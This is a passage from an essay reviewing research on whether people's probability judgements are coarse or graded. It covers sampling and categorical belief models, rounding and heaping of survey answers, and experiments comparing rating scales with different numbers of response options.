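She can't reach 63 percent with any of these values of β. Suppose that, given what she knows about bridges, each repair she imagines has a 63 percent chance of finishing on time. With β = 0.27, her estimate would be 59 percent about a third of the time, 77 percent about 29 times in 100 and 41 percent about 20 times in 100. Her estimates would be coarse and noisy. If she were asked many times and imagined five new repairs each time, her answers would average 62 percent. Her knowledge of bridges therefore contains the finer information, even though she never has a belief of 62 percent on any one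 occasion.

The grid also disappears quickly if the number of cases varies. Someone who considers one to five cases has eleven possible estimates even with β = 0, including 33, 67 and 75 percent. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the sampler accounted well for people's average judgements, but how well it accounted for the spread of an individual's answers depended on the number of samples the researchers assumed. So the model gives a reason to expect coarse estimates, but the experiments don't establish that people use five samples, or any other number.

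Limited memory could also restrict beliefs to a few levels. *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) gives the example of a referee deciding whether a player has committed a foul. Some players foul more often than others, so the referee should consider the player's record. He can't remember an exact probability for every player, so he sorts them into a few levels of dirtiness and remembers one probability for each level.

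Suppose a referee treats every player whose prior chance of having fouled is between 10 and 30 percent as if it were 20 percent, and that wrongly calling a foul is as bad as missing one. He will call a foul when what he sees is at least 4 times as likely if the player fouled as if he didn't. He should require 9 times for a player at 10 percent and only 2.3 times for one at 30 percent, so he is too quick to penalise the first and too slow to penalise the second. However, only his starting point is coarse. Evidence that is 3 times as likely under a foul moves him from 20 percent to 43 percent, and stronger or weaker evidence could move him to any other number. Varshney and Varshney analyse how well a decision-maker with limited storage would do, but they do not test whether people store probabilities this way.

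A third possibility is that people think in categories. *Thinking Through Categories* (Mullainathan, 2002) proposes an economic model in which people keep using one category until enough data suggests that another fits better, rather than adjusting their beliefs continuously. *Coarse Bayesianism* (Jakobsen, 2019) generalizes this idea. In its model, a person divides all possible beliefs into cells and picks a representative belief for each. When she learns something, she works out the belief that a Bayesian would reach, then adopts the representative belief of the cell that contains it.

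If Ana's cells are 20 points wide, with their midpoints as representatives, she will believe 70 percent whenever the Bayesian answer is between 60 and 80. News that should take her from 63 to 79 leaves her at 70, but news that should take her from 79 to 81 moves her to 90. Unlike the sampler, she would not reveal anything finer if asked repeatedly. But Jakobsen's procedure starts by computing the exact answer, so a person who followed it would briefly have a fine-grained probability. She might avoid computing it by ruling out cells until one remained.

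Categories can also affect which evidence people think is relevant. *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion* (Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2008) models people who group situations together and draw inferences the same way in all of them. A message that is informative in one situation therefore persuades them in another where it is uninformative. These people could still hold any degree of belief between 0 and 1, because their coarse categories group situations rather than levels of probability.

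### Graded but noisy confidence

Models in which confidence is continuous but noisy also fit confidence data well. Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2022) found that one such model was an excellent fit to a large set of choices and confidence ratings from earlier experiments.

Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, asked 60 people to identify noisy images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. They ran an artificial neural network on the same images to estimate the evidence for each digit, and compared seven ways of turning this evidence into confidence. In the best one, confidence depended on the difference in evidence between the top two digits. It clearly outperformed a model in which confidence was the probability that the chosen digit was correct.

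All seven models treated confidence as continuous, so the experiment did not test whether confidence is graded. It does show how badly a Bayesian model can do for reasons unrelated to coarseness, which is another reason to be careful when a discrete model beats a Bayesian one.

Comparisons between two decisions provide more direct evidence. Locke and colleagues showed people clouds of two or five dots and asked whether the centre of the distribution that produced them was left or right of the middle of the screen. After every two decisions, participants said which one they were more confident in. Many of the decisions were easy, so people using a rating scale might have chosen the top level repeatedly. If confidence had only two levels, many pairs would have tied, and people would have had to guess.

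If confidence were only ever high or low, and each decision were equally likely to produce either, half of all pairs would be ties. Someone who guessed on the ties and was otherwise perfectly consistent would choose the same decision 75 percent of the time when she saw a pair again. Locke and colleagues could measure this consistency because a coding error had made them repeat many sessions exactly, some as many as five times. People were more consistent than their best-fitting models predicted, even though those models treated confidence as graded.

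This suggests that the models contained too much noise or left out something that people reliably used. It is hard to reconcile with frequent guessing, though a participant with only two levels of confidence could also be consistent if she always chose the later decision when both felt the same. The models that best fitted most people used either the cloud's distance from the centre, scaled by uncertainty, or simple cues such as the number and spread of the dots. People may therefore make fine distinctions in confidence without calculating a probability.

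More recent work with the same method shows that such comparisons can also be biased, so a fine sense of confidence is not necessarily accurate. *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence* found that people's confidence favoured evidence that agreed with their built-in expectation that objects move slowly, even when the experiment made them equally likely to give each answer in two conditions.

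### How to tell noise from levels

Noise makes it hard to see from averages whether confidence has only a few levels. Suppose someone's confidence is always either 60 or 90 percent, but the same evidence doesn't always produce the same level. With weak evidence she reaches the higher level 10 percent of the time, so her average is 63 percent. As the evidence gets stronger she reaches it more often, up to 90 percent of the time, when her average is 87 percent. Her average rises smoothly, just as it would if her confidence were graded and rose from 63 to 87 percent.

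Their individual responses should look different. At the midpoint, the two-level person's confidence is 60 half the time and 90 the other half, while the graded person's confidence clusters around 75. But if further noise with a standard deviation of 15 points affects both people's responses, the two-level person's clusters merge into one broad hump. Two equally common, normally distributed clusters have separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, and 60 and 90 are exactly two apart.

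The linked decisions contain even less information, because each second answer is only "above" or "below". Researchers can estimate how often a person gives each answer for a given pair of signals, but they never see her switching point on a single trial, so they have to infer the levels from how those frequencies change with signal strength. A mixture of two switching points can produce almost the same frequencies as a mixture of many.

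A better test would change the evidence in small steps and keep other noise low. If people's confidence comes in discrete levels, their behaviour should stay the same over a range of evidence and then change abruptly. Researchers could also take two decisions from within one supposed level and ask which the person is more confident in. If the level is uniform, the decisions the person picks will be correct no more often than the ones they reject. Researchers should also compare any discrete model with a graded model that allows for noise and for people not making full use of their confidence, using data that neither model was fitted to.

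Beliefs about ordinary events would need a similar test. A researcher could show Ana photographs of many repair sites, each slightly further along than the last, and for each one let her choose between a bet on the repair and a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with a known proportion of red balls. The proportion at which she switches bets might change gradually from photograph to photograph, or it might stay the same for several and then jump. The photographs would have to leave out statistics on past repairs, because she could match those to an urn. People making real forecasts can use such statistics, so even clear jumps in this experiment would not show that their forecasts are limited to the same few levels.

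## What do people do with a probability scale from 0 to 100?

A percentage scale offers 101 possible answers, but when surveys ask people how likely something is, most answers fall on thirteen of them: the multiples of 10, plus 25 and 75. Survey researchers call this *heaping*.

The US Health and Retirement Study interviews older Americans every two years and asks them for the percent chance of various events. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, analysed all such questions from 2002 to 2014. The average respondent gave 107 answers over the seven rounds of interviews. This is how people answered three of the questions, in percent of all responses:

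| Answer | Living to 75 or beyond | Stock market higher in 12 months | Medical costs above $8,000 next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.9 | 33.5 | 7.9 |
| 0 or 100 | 20.4 | 9.0 | 26.0 |
| 25 or 75 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 10, 20, 80 or 90 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 32.7 |
| 30, 40, 60 or 70 | 12.0 | 20.2 | 9.2 |
| 5, 15, 85 or 95 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 12.0 |
| 35, 45, 55 or 65 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Other numbers below 25 or above 75 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
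| Other numbers from 26 to 74 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| No answer | 3.8 | 7.7 | 0.9 |

Ana's 63 would be a very unusual answer. Only about one response in 1,000 to the first two questions was an unrounded number in the middle of the scale. People give more exact answers near the ends, especially about large medical bills. This is sensible because a two-point increase triples a risk of 1 percent but hardly changes a risk of 51 percent.

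### Inferring how a person rounds

An answer of 30 might be exact, or it might be rounded from anything between 25 and 35. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed using a person's answers to other questions to infer how she rounds. If she has answered 5 elsewhere, she evidently doesn't round everything to the nearest 10. If she has only answered 0, 50 or 100, her 50 may mean anything from 25 to 75.

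In the 2006 interviews that Manski and Molinari used, about 4 percent of people gave only the answers 0, 50 and 100. Another 26 percent gave only multiples of 10, and a further 51 percent gave only multiples of 5. Another 12 percent gave at least one answer from 1 to 4 or from 96 to 99, and only 4 percent gave any other unrounded number.

Giustinelli and colleagues call these habits remarkably stable. They sorted people into seven categories by the most precise answer each person gave, and 78 percent of those who took part in both 2002 and 2014 were in the same category or a neighbouring one. But most people belong to two neighbouring categories, so about 69 percent would have matched this well even if their answers in the two years were unrelated, judging from the sizes of the categories. A single answer of 35 can also move someone from one category to the next, so people's habits may be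 steadier than this comparison suggests.

Giustinelli and colleagues pooled all seven rounds, which gave them enough answers to judge each person's rounding separately for health, finances and the economy. They also separated the ends of the scale (0 to 24 and 76 to 100) from the middle (25 to 75). They required more evidence than Manski and Molinari did. If someone answers 35, they look for a second answer at least as fine before concluding that she rounds to the nearest 5 in the middle. The range they assign may miss her belief if they assume she rounds more finely than she does, whereas assuming she rounds more coarsely only makes the range wider than necessary.

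In their example, a respondent answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about her finances. Both answers near the ends of the scale are multiples of 5 and both in the middle are multiples of 10, so they infer that she rounds to the nearest 5 or more finely near the ends, and to the nearest 10 or more finely in the middle. Her 5 becomes a range from 2.5 to 7.5, and her 30 a range from 25 to 35. The older method applied one rule to the whole scale, so it would have assumed that she rounds to the nearest 5 everywhere and turned her 30 into a range from 27.5 to 32.5.

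Adding up their detailed results for the questions about finances gives these shares of respondents:

| Inferred rounding | Ends of the scale | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 | 23% | 0.4% |
| Nearest 5 | 32% | 7% |
| Nearest 10 | 37% | 63% |
| Nearest 25 | – | 11% |
| Only 0 and 100 (ends) or only 50 (middle) | 8% | 11% |
| Unclear | 1% | 8% |

On these questions, 61 percent of people rounded more finely at the ends of the scale than in the middle, and 3 percent did the opposite. The difference was smaller for health (45 and 7 percent) and the economy (40 and 6 percent). A form with five equal boxes fits this behaviour badly because its lowest box puts 1 percent together with 19 percent, in a part of the scale where people make the finest distinctions.

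People with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded their answers less. They may have more precise beliefs or just be more comfortable with percentages.

The ranges are more believable than the bare numbers, but they depend on each person rounding similarly across a group of questions. Someone might say there is a 10 percent chance she will lose her job because she knows the firm well, and a 30 percent chance she will receive an inheritance because she has to give some answer. Her uncertainty about the inheritance could be far wider than 25 to 35 percent. Giustinelli and colleagues accept that some of their ranges will miss the person's actual belief, though less often than the bare numbers do. They later tested the method on the 2016 interviews and considered it validated.

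Ignoring rounding can mislead researchers. Suppose two people believe they have a 37 and a 38 percent chance of living past 75, and both round to the nearest 25. They report 25 and 50. A researcher who takes these numbers literally, and finds that the two people plan to work similar hours, may conclude that how long people expect to live hardly affects how much they plan to work.

### When 50 means "I don't know"

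Among the answers about living to 75, the number 50 appeared almost twice as often as 30, 40, 60 and 70 combined. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, investigated similar spikes in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. It seemed implausible that so many people sincerely meant 50 percent, and the researchers suspected that some were using 50 to say "fifty-fifty", in the everyday sense of having no idea.

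In their two studies, the spike at 50 appeared when people had to come up with their own number, and disappeared when they answered on a scale that showed the options. Seeing the options can't have taught anyone the risk of breast cancer, so the open question must have produced the extra 50s. This is a reason to show people the scale, but not to limit them to a few levels. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, used an explicit scale of numerical probabilities and also looked at how analysts might redistribute the excess 50s in existing data.

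Another approach is to ask people what they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. An analyst can then separate a 50 meant as an estimate from a 50 that means "I don't know".

Without such a question there is no good way to handle the 50s, as Gouret (2015) argues in *What can we learn from the fifties?*. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 70 believe an event has a 10 percent chance and 10 believe it has a 50 percent chance. The other 20 have no idea and say 50. The average belief among the first 80 is 15 percent. Taking every answer at face value gives an average of 22 percent, and throwing out all the 50s gives 10 percent.

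Some 50s fall between these two kinds because the person has only a vague opinion. *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (Gouret, 2016) found that a majority of the 50s, and many of the other multiples of 10, were gross roundings in survey questions whose format allowed an estimate of how much people had rounded.

### Why people round

Few of the German households in the Bundesbank survey said they rounded because they were uncertain. The survey also asked them to divide 100 percentage points among possible ranges of inflation, and Dovern and Glas used the spread of each household's answer to measure its uncertainty. Households whose single best forecast of inflation was a multiple of 5 had a standard deviation about 0.9 points higher than other households, a large difference given the average of 1.6. Yet households that said they rounded because they were uncertain were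 no more uncertain than those that gave other reasons. So either people don't know why they round, or something else, such as unfamiliarity with the subject, makes them both less certain and more likely to round.

Ruud, Schunk and Winter (2013), in *Uncertainty causes rounding*, tested this experimentally by varying the difficulty of a colour-detection task. People's answers heaped more on round numbers when the task was harder, and a statistical model of the answers linked the extra rounding to greater variance in people's beliefs. This is better evidence than a correlation in a survey, because the experimenters controlled the uncertainty. But a harder task also takes more effort, and people may round to save effort.

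McMahon, Petersen and Rholes (2026), in *Rounding Up*, criticise the colour experiment on these grounds and try to separate the two causes. They used 17,328 forecasts from 293 people in simulated economies. Participants forecast inflation one and two periods ahead and gave a range around each forecast as a measure of their uncertainty. They earned more for accurate forecasts, and for narrow ranges that contained the true figure. Some economies had larger shocks, which made inflation harder to predict. Some participants saw a simulated central bank's forecast as a single path, some saw the path with a spread of likely outcomes around it, some saw only the spread, and some saw no forecast.

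Inflation in these economies stayed close to zero, so McMahon and colleagues counted multiples of a tenth of a percentage point as round. About half of the forecasts were round by this definition. Compared with people who saw the single path, the other groups differed as follows:

| What participants saw | Extra uncertainty, one period ahead (standard deviations) | Extra rounding, one period ahead (percentage points) | Extra rounding, two periods ahead (percentage points) |
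|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | 9 | 13 |
| Path and spread | 0.42 | 5 | 7 |
| Spread only | 0.83 | 15 | 23 |

The participants who saw both the path and the spread were, if anything, less certain than those who saw nothing, but they seem to have rounded less. Their extra rounding is barely distinguishable from zero. Apparently people round less when they have a number to start from, even if they remain unsure of it. Uncertainty about the economy mattered too, since an unusually large shock raised rounding by about 5 points.

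McMahon and colleagues attribute 58 to 86 percent of the rounding that these two causes could explain to the difficulty of forming a forecast, and the rest to the unpredictability of the economy. But together the two causes explain very little of the rounding. For example, differences in what the central bank showed account for less than 3 percent of the variation in whether a forecast was round.

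People also round less with practice. In the New York Fed's survey of consumers, where people answer the same inflation question repeatedly, McMahon and colleagues found that 45 percent of new respondents gave multiples of 5 percent, compared with 30 percent of people who had been answering for ten months. A fall of a third in less than a year would be surprising if people rounded simply because they have only a few levels of belief. Practice also affects the survey's results, because new respondents who round forecast inflation almost 7 points higher than those who don't.

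In January 2026 Dovern registered a randomised trial that may provide more direct evidence from a survey. The trial gives people information about inflation to make them more or less certain, then measures how much they round.

### Being accurate and being informative

Someone who rounds also has to consider what the listener can use. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, proposed that people trade off accuracy against informativeness. In one of their studies, people learned that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and then judged two estimates of that number, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Ninety percent preferred the first, although only the second contains the right answer.

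In their model, the error of an estimate counts relative to the precision it claims. If t is the true value, m the middle of the range and g its width, the relative error is |t − m| / g. A wider range makes this smaller but is also less informative, so the model adds a penalty that grows with g. If we use a logarithm for the penalty, the total cost of an estimate is

cost = |t − m| / g + k × ln g

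where k is how much the listener cares about being informed. The narrow estimate has its middle at 145 and a width of 10, so its relative error is 14 / 10 = 1.4. The wide one has its middle at 175 and a width of 250, so its relative error is 16 / 250 = 0.06. With k = 1, the narrow estimate costs 1.4 + 2.3 = 3.7 and the wide one 0.06 + 5.5 = 5.6, so the narrow one is better. With k = 0.2, the costs are 1.9 and 1.2, and the wide one is better. The two are equally good when k is about 0.42.

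The person making the estimate doesn't know t but expects to be off by some amount e. Her expected loss is e / g + k × ln g, which is lowest when g = e / k. So if she cares about informing people, she should widen her range in proportion to the error she expects. A listener who has some idea of her k can then infer her uncertainty from the width.

People tend to choose finer scales when they know more. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight. The students could choose how finely to answer, for example with a century, a decade or a single year. They would have been right about 5 percent of the time if they had always used the finest scale, and 67 percent of the time if they had always used the second coarsest. On each scale they actually chose, they were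 right between 37 and 56 percent of the time, except on the coarsest, which covered every possible answer.

### What a round number reveals

These students were estimating dates and quantities, but people giving a probability can also choose how precisely to answer. If Ana says 63, she probably has something specific in mind, such as the record of past repairs. If she says 60, she may be less sure, and if she says 50, she may have no idea. With five boxes, people who would have said 63, 65 and 70 all tick "likely", and the asker loses this clue to how sure they are. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a survey in India that asked older people to put up to ten beans on a plate to show how likely they were to reach a certain age. They found this easier than stating a percentage, but they all had to round to the nearest 10 percent, even those who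 could have been more exact.

Some economists use rounding to measure uncertainty. Carola Binder developed a widely used method that infers uncertainty about inflation from forecasts that are multiples of 5 percent. Such a method has to allow for people who actually expect inflation of 5 percent. Dovern and Glas think this matters a great deal, because the most common reason households in their study gave for round numbers was that they actually expected those numbers.

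Rounding can also be a misleading clue to how unsure people are. Glas and Hartmann (2022), in *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys*, linked rounding by professional forecasters to forecasts that understate uncertainty. They suggest that forecasters who round rely more on judgement, which can make them overconfident. A round number may therefore reflect uncertainty when it comes from a household and overconfidence when it comes from a professional, so it is better to ask people how sure they are than to infer it from rounding.

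*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) gives forecasters similar advice. Someone who guesses that there is a 12 percent chance of a famine may prefer to say "10 percent" or "pretty unlikely" to avoid seeming to know the chance to the nearest point. But a listener can't tell whether "10 percent" is a rough guess or a careful estimate that happens to be round. Lewis recommends giving the 12 percent and saying separately how resilient it is, meaning how little further information is likely to change it.

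The worry about seeming too exact has some basis. When Yaniv and Foster asked a second group of students for ranges that they were 95 percent sure contained the answer, only 43 percent of the ranges did. The typical student would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to be right 95 percent of the time. A fine scale might lead people to make the same mistake by giving a number more exact than their knowledge supports.

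But hardly anyone in the Health and Retirement Study gave such precise answers in the middle of the scale. People can also be too precise without a scale prompting them. When Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precisely to answer questions, those who knew little often gave answers too narrow for them to be confident in, because a wide enough answer would have been uninformative. Five boxes wouldn't solve this problem, since a person with no idea about the bridge still has to tick one of them. People in the experiments could avoid it when "don't know" was among the answers, and a form can offer that option as easily with a percentage scale as with five boxes.

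## Do more response options give better answers?

Psychologists have compared rating scales of different lengths since the 1920s. In a typical experiment, people answer the same questions on scales with different numbers of options, and the researchers compare the reliability and validity of the answers. Most of these experiments use questionnaires about attitudes or personality, but designers of other kinds of questions also rely on them. Shah and his colleagues, for example, cite a study by Jones and Loe (2013) to support coarse formats.

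### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is consistency. Researchers can put the same questions to the same people a few weeks apart and correlate the two sets of scores, which gives the *test–retest reliability*. Or they can ask several questions meant to measure one thing and check whether people who score high on one also score high on the others. The usual measure of this is *Cronbach's alpha*. If k questions have equal variances and an average correlation of r with one another, then

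alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between questions is 0.5, alpha is 0.83 for five questions and 0.91 for ten. A long questionnaire can therefore be very reliable even if none of its questions is very reliable on its own.

*Validity* means that answers measure what they are meant to measure. Researchers usually test it by correlating people's scores with another measure that should be related, such as a separate rating or a record of what people did.

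### Where the gains level off

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant on five aspects of its service, such as promptness and cleanliness. Each person rated all five aspects eleven times, in random order, using a different scale each time. Ten of the scales had between 2 and 11 numbers to circle, and the other let people write any number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated all the ratings.

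At the start, each person gave an overall rating from 0 to 100. To test validity, Preston and Colman correlated this rating with the person's total for the five aspects. People also rated the scales from 0 to 100.

| Options | Test–retest reliability | Alpha | Correlation with overall rating | "Ease of use" | "Allowed you to express your feelings" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 79 | 18 |
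| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 81 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 82 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 84 | 64 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 81 | 63 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 82 | 69 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 82 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 81 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 77 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 74 | 79 |

Scales with two to four options did worst on nearly every measure. Adding options beyond about seven helped little, and the 101-point scale had lower test–retest reliability than the scales with eight or nine options. That drop is the best evidence here against very fine scales, but it is weak. With 55 pairs of scales compared, a couple of differences of this size could arise by chance. The 101-point scale was also the only one on which people wrote a number instead of circling one. The 101-point scale was still about as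 reliable as the five-point scale, and it correlated with the overall rating as highly as any other scale did.

Shah and Zhou say people are more comfortable giving coarse answers. These respondents did find the 101-point scale the hardest and slowest to use, but they also thought it let them express their feelings best. They found ten options about as easy as five.

Everyone in this experiment used every scale, so people could remember their answer on one and convert it to the next, which would make the scales look more alike than they are. Simms and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019) by randomly assigning 1,358 undergraduates to different versions of a personality questionnaire. They found that scales with two to five options measured less precisely than longer ones, but found no advantage in using more than six options or letting people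 mark a point on a line. Simms also recommends an even number of options in University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), because some people choose the middle one for reasons unrelated to the question. Similarly, some people answer "50" on a percentage scale when they mean "I don't know".

A larger and more recent experiment found gains well beyond six options. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, had 3,434 Taiwanese pupils rate their interest in various careers, using ten formats from five points to a continuous line. Averaged over six types of career, reliability rose from 0.72 with five points to 0.80 with seven and 0.83 with nine. The gains slowed sharply at about 7.6 options. Reliability stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 from 10 to 20 points, then reached 0.87 with 101 points and 0.88 with the line.

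Yang and colleagues think that other researchers missed the later gains partly because they grouped continuous answers into categories before analysing them. Simms and colleagues did this with the answers people marked on a line. But Preston and Colman analysed the 101-point answers as people wrote them, so grouping cannot explain the drop in their test–retest reliability. The way people answered may matter more, since the Taiwanese pupils moved an icon along a scale instead of writing a number. Different pupils also used the five-point and 101-point scales, and their reliability figures come from a statistical model rather than from asking the same pupils again later. The rise from five points to nine is more secure because the same pupils used those scales.

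In several of these experiments, more response options improved reliability but not validity. Simms and colleagues found that correlations with outside measures did not follow the same pattern as precision. Finn, Ben-Porath and Tellegen (2015), in *Dichotomous versus polytomous response options in psychopathology assessment*, noted the same mismatch in earlier research. Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?*, tested a common personality questionnaire on samples of 893 and 1,213 people and found no systematic effect on validity. Alpha was lower with fewer options, but not when they used a version that estimates how strongly the answers would correlate if people had not had to fit them into categories. This suggests that people judged equally well on the short scales, but that their answers recorded less of what they thought.

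### Consistent habits

Reliability can rise without validity partly because people have consistent habits in using scales. Some choose the ends whenever they can, some avoid them, and some tend to give high numbers. Psychologists call these habits *response styles*. Someone who tends to give high numbers will rate all five aspects of a restaurant highly, and will do so again two weeks later, which raises both alpha and the test–retest correlation.

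Suppose that differences in service contribute 4 units to the variance of people's ratings, differences in how generously people rate contribute 1 unit, and random noise contributes 1 unit. Test–retest reliability is then 5/6, or 0.83, although only 67 percent of the variance comes from differences in service. If a finer scale lets people's rating habits affect their answers more, so that generosity contributes 2 units, reliability rises to 6/7, or 0.86, while the share due to service falls to 57 percent.

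A tendency to rate generously could also have raised the validity figures in Preston and Colman's experiment, because the same person gave both the scale ratings and the overall rating on the same day. The overall rating ran from 0 to 100, which might have favoured the 101-point scale. Preston and Colman used the overall rating because they had no outside measure of how good the service was.

Response styles can make up a large part of a reliability figure. Kutscher and Eid (2024), in *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, asked 7,042 online workers eight questions about how well their lives were going, on a randomly assigned scale of 4, 6 or 11 points. Reliability was at least 0.90 by the ordinary measure, but after correction for response style it was only 0.64 to 0.67 with 4 points and 0.72 to 0.82 with 11. The longer scale was still more reliable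 after the correction, by a larger margin than most of those in Preston and Colman's table. The workers also answered on a scale they chose themselves, and more of them used the options as intended on that scale.

Labels also complicate the comparison. A designer can name each of five options but hardly each of 101, so changing the number of options often changes the wording too. Trevethan and Ma, in *Influence of Response-Option Combinations when Measuring Sense of Efficacy for Teaching*, raise the possibility that the number of options and their labels interact. They compared a seven-point scale with labels on every other point and a nine-point scale with labels only at the ends. A difference between two such scales could come from the extra points, the missing labels or both.

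Survey designers can also build a longer scale from two short questions. Malhotra and colleagues (2009) recommend first asking whether someone likes something, dislikes it or neither, then asking those who like or dislike it to choose among three degrees. This gives seven levels, although nobody sees more than three options at a time. In the same research, seven-point scales from like to dislike measured attitudes more accurately than scales with three, five or nine points.

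### Adding up many answers

Questionnaires can work well with coarse answers because researchers add up the answers to many questions. Two people with slightly different attitudes may both answer "yes" to one question, but over twenty questions the one with the stronger attitude will probably say "yes" more often.

Suppose that half the variance in each answer comes from the attitude that the questionnaire is meant to measure and half from things peculiar to the question. If everything is normally distributed and a yes-or-no format splits people at the average, the total score correlates with the attitude as follows:

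| Number of questions | Fine scale | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

With one question, the yes-or-no format loses a fifth of the correlation. With 20, it loses less than a twentieth.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated answers from 200 people. With 11 questions, reliability rose from 0.81 with three options to 0.86 on a continuous scale. With 61 questions, it rose only from 0.97 to 0.98. *Comparison of two rating scales with the orofacial esthetic scale* found a similar result in real answers to seven questions about how people feel about the look of their mouth and face. Merging 11 options into 5 hardly reduced the reliability of the total score.

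In both cases the researchers took fine-grained answers and rounded them afterwards, so they measured only the information lost by rounding. If people answer more consistently or carefully when they see fewer options, neither method would detect it.

### Scoring translations

In the annual evaluation of machine translation, judges at first rated the fluency and accuracy of translations separately. The organisers switched to asking which of several translations was better, partly because the judges disagreed so much. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* that judges disagreed about that too.

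Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, suspected that the usual five-point scale made ratings less consistent, because a judge might repeatedly have to choose between two categories that both fit badly. They had online workers rate the fluency of 560 translations, either on a five-point scale or by marking a line from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

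Each batch of 100 sentences included some exact repeats and some copies that the researchers had damaged by duplicating two words in the wrong places. A careful worker should give a repeat about the same score as the original and a damaged copy a clearly lower one. The researchers tested statistically whether each worker scored them this way, and only 13 percent of those who used the line passed.

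To compare the two scales, they cut the line into five equal parts and calculated *kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance. When workers saw a sentence again, they put it in the same fifth 59.7 percent of the time. Chance would produce about 20 percent, so kappa is (0.597 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50.

| Kappa | Same judge, five points | Same judge, line | Different judges, five points | Different judges, line |
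|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0.505 | 0.496 | 0.160 | 0.119 |
| Workers who passed the test | 0.517 | 0.647 | 0.084 | 0.128 |
| Passed, with scores adjusted for each judge | – | – | – | 0.169 |

Without the test, judges were slightly less consistent on the line than on the five-point scale. Dividing the line into intervals for the comparison put it at a disadvantage, since a judge who marked 59 and then 61 counted as disagreeing with herself. But judges' original marks on the line also varied. A judge's two scores for the same sentence differed by 14 points on average, and two different judges' scores differed by 29.

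The large improvement to 0.647 appeared only among the workers who passed the test. Some of it is due to selection, since people who score repeats erratically are likely to fail. Agreement between different judges is harder to raise this way. Even after Graham and colleagues also adjusted for how generous each judge was and how widely her scores varied, it reached 0.169, barely above the 0.160 from five-point answers with no checks.

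The line therefore helped because it gave the researchers enough detail to find careless workers and correct for generous ones, not because people judged more consistently on it. The researchers didn't try adjusting the five-point answers for each worker, which might have improved those answers too.

Graham and colleagues later reported that their method is substantially better at detecting real differences between translation systems, which is what the scores are for. The field has since moved from ranking translations back to scoring them.

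### Judging political statements

Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, compared scales on a task closer to belief. They took 120 statements by American politicians and 60 by Australian ones, all of which professional fact-checkers had already labelled. Online workers looked for evidence with a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' own pages, then judged how true each statement was. Each worker used only one of three scales: three levels, six levels from "lie" to "true", or a slider from 0 to 100. Ten workers judged each statement on each scale.

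Individual workers often disagreed, but their combined judgements agreed well with the fact-checkers once the researchers merged some of the levels of truth. The agreement was very similar on all three scales, and Roitero and colleagues conclude that the scale did not affect the quality of the judgements. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) reports that workers who judged the same statements on five levels did about as well. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) reports that an earlier comparison of six levels with a scale from 0 to 100 found high agreement with experts on both.

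These results are good news for anyone who can afford ten workers per statement. Averaging over people recovers detail just as adding up questions does, because the mean of ten answers on a three-level scale can take 21 different values. Averaging requires treating the levels as numbers. In an example from Roitero and colleagues, four workers rate a statement at the lowest of six levels and six rate it at the second lowest. Another statement is rated second lowest by six workers and "true", the highest level, by four. Both statements have the same most common answer and the same median, but if the levels count from 0 to 5, their means are 0.6 and 2.6.

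The fact-checkers' labels had only three or six levels, so they could not show whether workers who used the slider made finer distinctions correctly. Also, how true a statement is differs from how likely it is to be true, since a worker can be certain that a claim is half true.

### One question about one belief

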